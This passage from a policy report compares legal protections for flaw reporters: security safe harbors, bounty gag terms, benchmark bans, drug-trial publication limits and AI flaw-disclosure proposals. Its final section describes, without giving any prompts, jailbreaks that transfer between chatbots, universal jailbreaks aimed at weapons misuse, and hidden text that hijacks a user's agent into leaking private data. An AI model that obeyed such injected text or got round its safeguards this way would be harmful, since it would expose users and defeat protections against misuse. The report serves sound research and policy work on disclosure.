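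GitHub reduces this risk for people who report flaws that affect other companies. It shares the content of a report with an affected company only after the company promises in writing not to take legal action, and it keeps the researcher's identity private unless the researcher agrees to reveal it. But GitHub warns that a court could order it to disclose more.

The clause does not bind prosecutors either. GitHub promises not to notify law enforcement about good-faith violations, but the police could learn of the test another way. The owner's permission would then make a CFAA case harder to prove. *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy have also lowered the risk of federal charges, but the tested computer may be in another country, where neither applies.

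### The order to US federal agencies

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01 in September 2020. It gave most federal executive agencies 180 days to publish a disclosure policy, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The policy could start with a single system, but by September 2022 it had to cover all of the agency's systems on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*.

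Each agency must commit in its policy not to recommend or pursue legal action over good-faith research. CISA strongly encourages agencies to use its wording unchanged, because it wrote the text to avoid intimidating legal language. Agencies must also accept anonymous reports, unlike most of the AI reporting systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared.

In 2021 CISA launched a shared platform to receive and sort reports of security flaws for federal agencies. By the end of 2022 it had 40 agency programmes and had received 4,091 unique submissions, according to SC Media. Of these, 1,330 were valid, and agencies had fixed 1,119 of the flaws, taking 38 days on average. In 2023 the platform received 7,058 submissions for 51 agencies, The Record reported. It identified 1,094 valid reports that year, and agencies fixed 872 flaws.

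The figures cover many real flaws, some of which might have stayed open much longer without the programme. But no comparable count exists from before the directive, so the figures don't show how many reports it added. They also don't show how much of any increase came from the legal promise and how much from having an easy place to send a report.

An organisation that invites reports from everyone also needs staff to read thousands that turn out to be invalid. Only 15.5% of the submissions in 2023 were valid, compared with 32.5% up to the end of 2022. Part of the fall may come from a difference in counting, because the earlier figure excluded duplicates.

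### Countries that changed their criminal law

Unlike a company's promise, a statute can limit what prosecutors may do. It can also protect research on systems whose owners have never published a policy.

Belgium's protection took effect in February 2023. It covers people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, provided they do not intend to defraud or cause harm and do no more than is necessary. They must report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and they need the centre's agreement before they publish. A Belgian researcher is safer while testing than an American one, but has less control over when the public hears about the flaw.

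Portugal changed its cybercrime law through a decree in December 2025, which came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The exemption for security researchers can apply even without explicit authorisation, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities and use proportionate methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* adds that they must not violate protected personal data or act for economic advantage. The condition on economic advantage could worry researchers who hope for a bounty, although the decree allows normal payment for professional work.

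Germany had no such law when a programmer who was investigating a problem for a client found a password in software from the company Modern Solution. The password opened a database with the details of about 700,000 shoppers. He reported the flaw, and in January 2024 a court fined him €3,000 for accessing the data. That November the justice ministry published a draft law that would have exempted people who access a system to find a flaw and report it, but the governing coalition collapsed within days. In its founding agreement, the coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research.

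The British government has gone further towards changing its law, but the change may protect very few people. In May 2026 it announced that it would update the Computer Misuse Act as part of the National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that the government had not yet published a draft. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, later told The Record that the proposed defence was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped and covered only scanning for known vulnerabilities.

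*The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't*, a critical account by the consultancy Steelwise, reports that the defence would apply only to British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold the council's top accreditation, in an industry of about 70,000. Researchers relying on the defence would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without checking whether an attacker could use it. If the final bill keeps these limits, most British researchers will still depend on permission from the system's owner.

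The same reform would introduce "cybercrime risk orders", which could restrict what suspected cybercriminals do online even before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that a senior police official expects them in late 2027 or early 2028. The official wants them for cases like the 2024 attack on London's transport authority, which cost it an estimated £29 million. Researchers will want to see whether the bill clearly exempts good-faith work from these orders.

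### Adoption and continuing threats

Disclosure policies are now common. FireBounty, an online directory, lists 52,235, though the total does not show how many include a legal promise. HackerOne (2022) says it launched its standard clause in November 2022 because researchers still feared legal action. The clause was optional at first but is now the default for new programmes, and organisations must ask to opt out.

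Governments are also pushing private companies to adopt disclosure policies. In July 2026 CISA and agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up a disclosure programme, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most products with digital elements to have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027. The Act does not require the policy to include a safe harbor, so a company could comply and still keep its right to sue.

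Security researchers still face legal threats. In August 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf, a security researcher, after a ransomware attack. The mayor had said the stolen data was unusable, but Goodwolf downloaded it from the criminals' website and showed journalists that it contained residents' personal details. The city obtained a temporary court order against him. A standard safe harbor probably would not have helped him, because he was studying stolen data and not testing the city's systems.

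Nobody has a full count of such threats, because a researcher who gives in to a lawyer's letter may never mention it. The founders of disclosure programmes don't regard the problem as solved. In a post for Bugcrowd, another company that runs bounties, a co-founder of disclose.io credits standard wording with making disclosure normal at many companies, but writes that unclear laws have led to threats against ethical hackers and even to jail. He has a commercial interest in more programmes, but the German and Ohio cases support his point about the law.

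### Can a bounty buy silence?

Critics of bounty programmes mainly object that companies can use them to pay for secrecy. Private programmes admit only invited researchers, who may have to keep even the programme's existence confidential. A company can also make payment conditional on a nondisclosure agreement. It then has less reason to fix the flaw, because it no longer faces a deadline after which the researcher would publish it.

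In 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that a website could turn on the camera of a Mac user who had installed the video-calling program Zoom. Zoom offered him a bounty, but the terms would have stopped him from publishing his findings even after Zoom fixed the flaw. He refused the money, waited 90 days and published. Within days, Zoom and Apple removed the component responsible.

Kevin Finisterre had a similar dispute with the drone maker DJI in 2017. He had found that DJI had left the keys to its servers in public code, and the company offered him $30,000. He thought the agreement it sent him threatened his freedom to speak, and he said DJI had raised a possible claim under the CFAA in a letter. He gave up the money and published his account. DJI replied that it had asked him to accept standard bounty terms, which protect confidential data and give a company time to investigate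 and fix a flaw.

In the worst known case, which did not involve good-faith research, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016 and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, and they signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

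Companies that run bounties have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Publishing the details of a flaw before it is fixed puts users in danger, and a private programme lets a small company begin with a few trusted testers instead of having to sort through thousands of poor reports. Taking part is also voluntary, so a researcher who dislikes the terms can turn down the money, as Leitschuh did.

That choice is hard for someone who relies on bounties for income. It also carries legal risk. A safe harbor normally covers only people who follow the programme's policy, so if the policy forbids publication, the company may be able to argue that a researcher who publishes has lost legal protection. HackerOne rejects removing protection retroactively, but a company that writes its own terms does not have to follow that position.

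A time limit on silence would meet most of the companies' concerns. DJI's stated reasons justify silence while engineers are working on a fix, but do not explain why Zoom wanted Leitschuh to stay silent after the fix was finished.

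## How were gag terms ended in product reviews, benchmarks and drug trials?

US law now voids most contract terms that stop consumers from reviewing a product. But many software licences still forbid customers to publish benchmarks, and drug companies still restrict what researchers may publish about most trials the companies fund. Journals and lawmakers have had more success in making trial results public by other routes than in changing the trial contracts.

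### The origin of the DeWitt clause

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing how well different products do the same task. In 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, wrote one for databases with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They ran it on several products and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow. eWeek, which interviewed DeWitt, reported that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of DeWitt's department. Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats a story that Ellison wanted DeWitt dismissed, but marks it as hearsay.

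Oracle then added a term to its licence that forbade customers to publish benchmarks without its approval. Other vendors copied this "DeWitt clause". Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes Microsoft's version for SQL Server, which requires customers to get "prior written approval" before disclosing benchmark results to anyone else.

Customers under such a clause can still test the product, but they can't publish the results, so every other buyer has to repeat the test. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) calls the clause a primary reason published benchmarks often compare anonymous systems. Iterate.ai's employees likewise left one AI provider unnamed in their comparison. Some people never run the test because they could not publish the result, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*.

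Vendors argue that requiring reviewers to ask for consent first ensures that they have the latest version and its documentation (as summarised in FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003)). This concern is reasonable, because an outdated product can look worse than the one on sale, but a vendor that can refuse consent can also block an accurate result.

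### New York's case against Network Associates

Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, had a broader ban. On its disks and download page, it told customers not to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its consent.

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, programs that block unwanted network traffic, including Network Associates' Gauntlet. The magazine had apparently asked the company for permission and been refused. After Gauntlet did poorly in the review, the company quoted the clause in a protest to the magazine. *State Standing Up for Users* (Dyck, 2002) reports that the company demanded a correction or retraction.

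New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and sued the company in February 2002. He argued that the clause harmed the public by censoring discussion of a product's flaws, as Pinsent Masons' *New York sues for right to criticise McAfee software* reports. The company replied that it had never enforced the clause, that there was no evidence the clause had deterred anyone, and that other software companies had similar terms.

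In January 2003 a trial judge, Marilyn Shafer, ruled for the state on the narrow ground that the notice's reference to "rules and regulations" could deceive customers (FindLaw, *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*). The licence agreement in the box did not contain the ban and stated that it was the entire contract, so a customer who read both documents might think the ban came from some outside law. The state did not have to show that the notice had misled or silenced anyone, because New York prohibits business practices that have the capacity to deceive.

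Shafer ordered Network Associates to stop selling software with the notice, and to tell the attorney general 30 days before adding any new restriction on publishing tests or reviews. She could not yet set a fine, because the state wanted 50 cents for each violation and nobody had counted them. She did not decide that companies may never ban benchmarks, so a vendor could still put a plainly worded ban in the licence itself and argue that it deceived nobody.

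In 2001 the company had already begun to replace the ban with a request that testers contact it to check they had the current version. This addressed the vendors' stated concern about outdated tests without giving the company a veto. But the attorney general found a licence printed that September that still restricted benchmarks, so the company's promise to stop was not enough.

The ruling had little visible effect on the rest of the industry. Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all still had DeWitt clauses in April 2003, according to *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003).

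### Vendors that now allow benchmarks

Some vendors later gave up their bans for commercial reasons. By January 2020, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let customers publish benchmarks if they agreed that AWS could also test their products and publish the results. Small Datum (2020), a database blog, points out that this might let AWS respond to a competitor whose terms forbid benchmarks.

Databricks adopted a similar condition in November 2021, just after publishing an excellent result for its own system and a poor one for its competitor Snowflake. Snowflake, whose terms did not ban benchmarks at the time, quickly disputed the comparison and explained how anyone could repeat its own test for about $300, according to Small Datum (2021). The database companies SingleStore and PlanetScale have also renounced their clauses, in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*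 and Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, respectively.

This kind of condition places no burden on a hospital or university that has no competing product to test. But Databricks changed its terms when it had a good result to advertise, and a vendor that expects poor results has much less reason to do the same.

No one seems to have systematically counted the clauses that remain. Cube calls them common in proprietary software, and Dicken writes that many cloud vendors restrict comparative benchmarks. benchANT, which tests databases, found "DeWitt clauses everywhere" among vendors of vector databases, which many AI applications use to search text and images. Some of those clauses forbid even running a benchmark. All three claims come from companies with a commercial interest in open comparisons, so a neutral survey of current licences would be better evidence.

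### What the Consumer Review Fairness Act voids

Congress dealt with consumer reviews more directly. In December 2016, the month in which the Cures Act became law, it enacted the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*. The Act applies to "form contracts", which have standard terms that an individual gets no meaningful chance to negotiate. It voids any term in such a contract that:

- forbids or restricts a review of the seller's goods, services or conduct
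- imposes a penalty or fee for a review
- makes the customer hand over ownership of a review

"Review" here covers speech, writing and pictures, and includes a "performance assessment" or similar analysis. A company breaks the law by offering a contract with a forbidden term, even if it never enforces the term.

The Act does not change defamation law, so a company can still sue over a false and damaging claim. A contract may also forbid the disclosure of trade secrets, confidential commercial information, private medical files or content that is clearly false or misleading. Another exception covers "potentially damaging computer code". A company could therefore use this exception to stop a customer from publishing a working program that exploits a security flaw, but not to stop a plain description of the flaw.

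### Who enforces the Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, and state attorneys general and other state consumer officials can also sue. The FTC said it brought its first cases solely under the Act in May 2019, against a heating and electrical contractor, a flooring company and a horseback riding business. It brought two more in June, against home rental companies. One of these companies used a contract that required any customer who left a review of less than five stars to pay $25,000, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Suppressing Customer Reviews Not Shore to Please the FTC*. All five companies settled.

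The agency has since used the Act in larger cases about alleged fraud. In 2024 it sued several businesses that sold online stores as an easy source of income, some of them claiming that AI would run the stores. The suits also included allegations about gag clauses (Covington & Burling summarises the cases). The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* against FBA Machine alleges that customers lost at least $15.9 million and that the company used non-disparagement clauses to threaten people who complained. Another defendant, Ascend, accepted a permanent injunction and a money judgment in August 2025 without admitting liability, according to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025).

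These cases show that the FTC will act against gag clauses, but the defendants were small local businesses and alleged swindlers. None of the cases concerned a report of an AI flaw. The FTC's warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 concerned a separate rule on how companies handle online reviews, not gag clauses in contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025).

### Would the Act protect a post about a chatbot?

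Suppose a patient pastes a hospital record into a chatbot, notices that the summary omits a penicillin allergy and posts a screenshot. The Consumer Review Fairness Act would probably void any term in a form contract that forbade the post. Online terms of service can count as form contracts, according to ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*. InfoLawGroup's *Watch Out for Non-disparagement Provisions in Your Consumer Contracts* notes that the FTC also interprets the Act as covering social media posts, photos and videos.

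The Act applies less clearly if the patient uses a free version, because it covers contracts used "in the course of selling or leasing" goods or services. The patient could argue that the company sells subscriptions under the same terms.

An outside researcher with a personal account could make a similar argument about a benchmark, since the Act protects performance assessments. The company might reply that its terms make performance data confidential, but the Act's exception is for confidential information "obtained from a person", and the researcher produced the figures by testing the product. This reading would also weaken DeWitt clauses in standard licences that individuals accept, although none of the FTC cases described here tested it.

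The Act does not stop a company from forbidding automated testing or closing a tester's account. If a company closed an account because of a bad review, the user could argue that this was a penalty, but would have to show that the review was the real reason.

The Act gives the least protection to the people with the best evidence about missing allergies. It probably wouldn't help a hospital. According to ZwillGen, contracts between businesses are likely not covered, because the Act protects individuals. Nor does the Act cover contracts that the customer had a real chance to negotiate. It also expressly excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, which leaves out AI company staff and many contracted evaluators.

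### Two drug trials that sponsors tried to keep quiet

In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, the leading thyroid pill in the United States, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's maker paid for the study under a contract that forbade publication of the results without the company's written consent. Dong found that the four products were equivalent, so patients could save money by switching.

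The medical journal JAMA accepted the paper, but Dong withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, had threatened to sue, and the university's lawyers had warned her that she would have to defend herself. Boots maintained that the study was badly flawed. After the press reported the dispute and the FDA pressed the company, Synthroid's new owner stopped opposing publication, and JAMA published the study in April 1997. The paper estimated that switching could save $356 million a year.

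Another dispute concerned patients' safety. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the bodies of people who need frequent transfusions. In 1996 she concluded that it was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform them. The sponsor, Apotex, disagreed with her findings, ended the trials and threatened legal action if she disclosed the risk. One of her contracts barred disclosure without the company's consent until a year after the trial.

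Olivieri told her patients anyway and published her findings in 1998. An independent inquiry supported her in 2001 and criticised the hospital and university for failing to defend her. Regulators in Europe and the United States later approved deferiprone for some patients, so experts could reasonably disagree about how serious the risk was. But her patients needed to know about her disagreement with the company while they were taking the drug.

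### The journals' rule

In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would not publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Drug companies want their results in these journals because doctors read them, so researchers could cite the rule when negotiating contracts.

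The wording was once less strict. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, quote a version in which editors "may choose not to consider" an article if a sponsor has asserted control over it. The committee later advised authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to publish "when and where they choose".

The rule's basic weakness is that an editor cannot reject a paper that the sponsor never lets the author submit. Editors also depend on what authors tell them about their contracts. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 published trials with their protocols, which set out in advance how a trial will run. The protocols all described publication rights, but 197 of the articles did not mention them. In 18 cases, the article suggested that the authors had been free to publish, while the protocol gave the company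 a right to review or reject the paper.

Universities could have refused such contracts, and many said they would. In a 2004 survey that Kasenda and colleagues cite, about 85% of 107 US medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. An earlier survey of 108 schools found that they routinely took part in industry research that did not meet the editors' standards.

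### Did the contracts change?

Restrictions were about as common a decade after the journals' rule as before it. The best comparison comes from Denmark, where researchers have examined trial protocols from three periods. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained the most recent set through freedom of information requests and also report the two earlier Danish results in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. The table adds Kasenda and colleagues' figure for three other countries.

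| Ethics committees approved the trials in | Country | Trials that gave the company some control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Denmark | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| 2000–03 | Switzerland, Germany and Canada | 393 of 456 that described an agreement (86%) |
| 2004 | Denmark | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| 2012–13 | Denmark | 29 of 32 funded mainly or only by industry (91%) |

These totals combine mild restrictions with severe ones. Of the 42 trials in the 2012–13 sample, which included those with only partial industry support, the company could review a paper before publication in 30, delay publication in 21, and require the researchers to comply with its comments in 13. Kasenda and colleagues could not distinguish a right to review from a right to reject, because the protocols were too vague. The contracts may therefore have become milder in ways the percentages do not show.

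It is also hard to tell how often companies used these rights. In the data from Kasenda and colleagues, researchers had published 61% of the trials with restrictions and 72% of those without. Only 39 trials had no restrictions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 also had an academic sponsor, which could itself affect publication.

None of the 30 Danish trials with restrictions in 2012–13 mentioned them in the consent documents given to patients, so patients were rarely in a position to object. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, so they could not publish their detailed data on secrecy.

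Some trial sponsors can still veto publication outright. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham* (2026), the protocol for a trial of a back pain treatment, prohibits investigators from publishing results without the sponsor's written consent. The protocol for a trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, has a similar veto, although the sponsor promises to disclose the results whatever they are (*Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, 2022).

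Kasenda and colleagues argue that two concerns justify delaying publication but never permanently banning it. A hospital that publishes its share of a larger trial's results early may mislead readers, and a company may need time to apply for a patent.

### Making companies report results

Lawmakers and journals also tried public registration of trials, which does not depend on changing the contract. From 2005 the journal editors' committee required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. A register shows that a trial exists and what it set out to measure, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on the US government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

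In 2007, Congress required many clinical trials to be registered and their results reported, and a 2016 rule set out the details, according to King & Spalding. The company or researcher responsible for a trial normally has a year after it ends to post the results, and a contract cannot excuse them from this duty. The law does not cover the earliest human trials, known as Phase 1, or small feasibility studies of medical devices.

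FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the register. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed 6,763 studies and found that even for approved drugs, results took more than a year to appear on average.

Doctors cannot see trial results that go unreported, whatever the reason. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026), Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most failures to report have more ordinary causes, such as staff turnover or a sponsor that no longer exists.

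Penalties have been rare. A company can be fined up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding and can lose federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, Wicks and Clissold report. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists no fine for any of the eight. The agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices after a campaign group petitioned it, but refused the group's request for fines (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). The FDA sent letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

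Mandatory reporting would also have come too late for Olivieri's patients, who needed a warning during the trial. The law requires the responsible party to post results, but it does not free individual researchers to explain them or publicly disagree with the sponsor.

### The four levers compared

| Lever | Example | What it achieved | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void the clause | Consumer Review Fairness Act | Companies cannot use standard terms to ban consumers' reviews | Leaves out employees, contractors and probably businesses; does not protect testing or accounts |
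| Refuse to publish work done under it | Medical journals' 2001 rule | Gave researchers a reason to reject a sponsor's veto | Restrictions stayed in about nine in ten Danish industry trials; blocked papers never reach an editor |
| Require disclosure whatever the contract says | US law on trial results | About 70% of the trials very likely to be covered have submitted results | About 30% have not; the FDA lists no fines; researchers may still be unable to speak |
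| Sue under deception law | New York v. Network Associates | Stopped one company's notice without proof that it had silenced anyone | Other vendors kept their bans, and a clearly worded ban may not be deceptive |

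## What protection for AI flaw reports has been proposed or adopted?

Outside researchers who test AI systems rely mostly on developers' voluntary promises for protection. Those promises usually cover security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, but often leave out false or harmful answers. Researchers proposed wider protection in 2024 and 2025, and since January 2026 companies have been able to adopt a standard clause for AI research. The strongest commitment so far is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it covers only the most serious risks. A review of ten US state bills on advanced AI found that none protected outside testers.

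### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise not to sue follows the standard clause from computer security, which does not include a promise about accounts.

Both promises would cover research into any flaw, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids users from provoking. A typical security clause allows a researcher to look for a way to read other people's chats. This proposal would also allow them to test whether a chatbot produces hate speech when asked, or to count the allergies missing from its summaries of hospital records.

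In return, researchers would have to obey the law, test only the systems the policy lists, avoid harming other users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. Anyone who met these conditions would qualify for protection, whether a professor, a nurse or an artist. Longpre and colleagues took the idea of basing protection on conduct from a 2022 proposal for research on social media.

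Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. A company with sole discretion could withdraw its promise just when the findings embarrass it. Under the proposal, researchers could defend their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Going to court is expensive, so the proposal would reduce a researcher's risk without removing it.

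The legal promise also would not change criminal law. Producing some images is a crime whatever the purpose, so a researcher who tests whether an image generator will make them could be prosecuted even with the developer's permission. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, provide a safe harbor themselves. They thought this might require a statute, but that a prosecution policy like the US Justice Department's was another option.

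### How to vet researchers without letting companies choose their critics

The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies, such as universities and nonprofits, could approve researchers in advance. The developer would give each body its own API keys to share with the researchers it approved. The developer could then trace any misuse to the body that issued the key, and that body would be responsible for it.

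There is a precedent in social media research, where the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for independent access to data on Meta's users. Longpre and colleagues proposed a pilot for AI through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers.

A company could still defeat the purpose by working with only a few friendly universities. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that the national programme help choose the partners. Their plan could also leave out people who do not belong to an institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, might have struggled to find a university willing to take responsibility for his tests.

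Under the proposal, companies unwilling to share control over access could instead publish their criteria, answer applications within a set time, explain each decision and let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer found that the research was in good faith, the company would restore the account. The model wording also forbids a company to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. But it commits the company only to "all reasonable efforts" to avoid penalising researchers. Suspended researchers would also stay locked out during an appeal, so advance approval would suit a long study better.

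Three of the researchers took the idea to policymakers that June. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encourages bounties and legal protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. The following February, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that no major developer had comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

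### The 2025 proposal for flaws that several companies share

A safe harbor only helps researchers who know where to send their reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from 24 organisations, addressed both safe harbors and where to send reports. Its authors included academics, lawyers, and people from Google, Microsoft and bounty companies.

In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel explain that AI flaws often "transfer". A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may also work on its competitors, so if the finder publishes it immediately, attackers can use it against all of them.

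The paper first proposes the standard flaw report described earlier, which also includes tags that help engineers decide what to fix first. It then recommends that each developer replace its single email address for reports with a disclosure programme that lets researchers report anonymously and still answer questions while engineers try to reproduce the flaw. The programme's policy would cover safety as well as security, set rules for testers and protect those who follow them from liability.

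Longpre and Appel also want a company to refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This would shift the burden of proof on good faith, so a researcher who did nothing wrong would have less to prove than under the 2024 proposal.

The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect several companies. The center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a date for publishing sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

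The center might be useful in a case like the hospital's, where summaries left out allergies. A small firm may have built the summary tool on a large developer's model, and the hospital may know only the small firm's name. If the model causes the fault, other products that use it could be leaving out allergies too, and the center could warn their makers. The company with the most to lose from publication would also no longer decide when to publish. However, someone would have to pay for the center, and if developers did, researchers might doubt its independence.

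### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne's standard security clause covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a separate clause, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that HackerOne did so because the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers does not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had already pressed the department for guidance on this.

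A company that adopts the clause recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. It agrees not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work. According to HackerOne's customer guide, the clause covers tests of a model's behaviour, unintended outputs, ways around safety measures and robustness problems. A missing allergy is an unintended output, so a researcher who counted such omissions would have a good argument for protection.

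The guide also applies HackerOne's existing rules on good faith to this clause, so a company should not be the only judge of good faith and should not withdraw protection retroactively.

The clause has several limits:

- It applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The small firm in the hospital example could authorise tests of its own product, but perhaps not an attack on the large developer's model inside it.
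- It does not change which systems a programme covers. A company that invites tests of its website does not open its chatbot to testing by adopting the clause.
- Companies have to opt in, unlike with the security clause.
- The commitments that HackerOne lists do not include keeping the researcher's account open.

It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and its announcement mentions Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs only as customers. Adopters can show a badge on their programme page, so researchers can check companies one at a time. The AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty from May 2026, but that doesn't prove Anthropic rejected it.

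### What the main developers offer now

Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. The policy, dated 7 May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). People can report these problems to a separate email address.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It generally presumes good faith if they keep to its research guidelines, but it has kept the kind of discretion that Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024. The promise also covers only research that follows the policy, which is about security vulnerabilities. So although Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks by email, it doesn't clearly promise them legal protection for finding them.

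Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) supports a researcher's right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. In practice, the researcher must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic promises never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The policy asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation, so they must coordinate these reports themselves.

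Until May 2026 Anthropic also ran a separate disclosure programme on HackerOne. The programme's closing record (Anthropic, 2026) lists it as protected by HackerOne's standard security clause. HackerOne's guide rejects one-sided decisions about good faith, but the programme's own text gave Anthropic the final decision, so each side in a dispute could have cited the text that favoured it. In the record for the current bounty, the field for the standard clause is blank.

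Anthropic has paid for some safety flaws through more selective programmes. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work consistently across many topics, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It sought jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tested an unreleased system, and the first participants came from an earlier programme. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the programs that screen for forbidden uses.

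OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, many of which involve AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). For example, it accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI had threatened to cut off users who tried to uncover its o1 model's reasoning, so the bounty gives researchers a safer way to report at least some of the same problems.

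General jailbreaks remain out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. But OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. The missing allergy might qualify, because the harm is obvious and the prescription tests described earlier suggest that the fix could be simple.

The launch announcement does not mention legal protection. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions, so any promise of legal protection in those rules presumably applies to both. In 2024 OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. On its main disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith research and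 refers people to the bounty rules for details.

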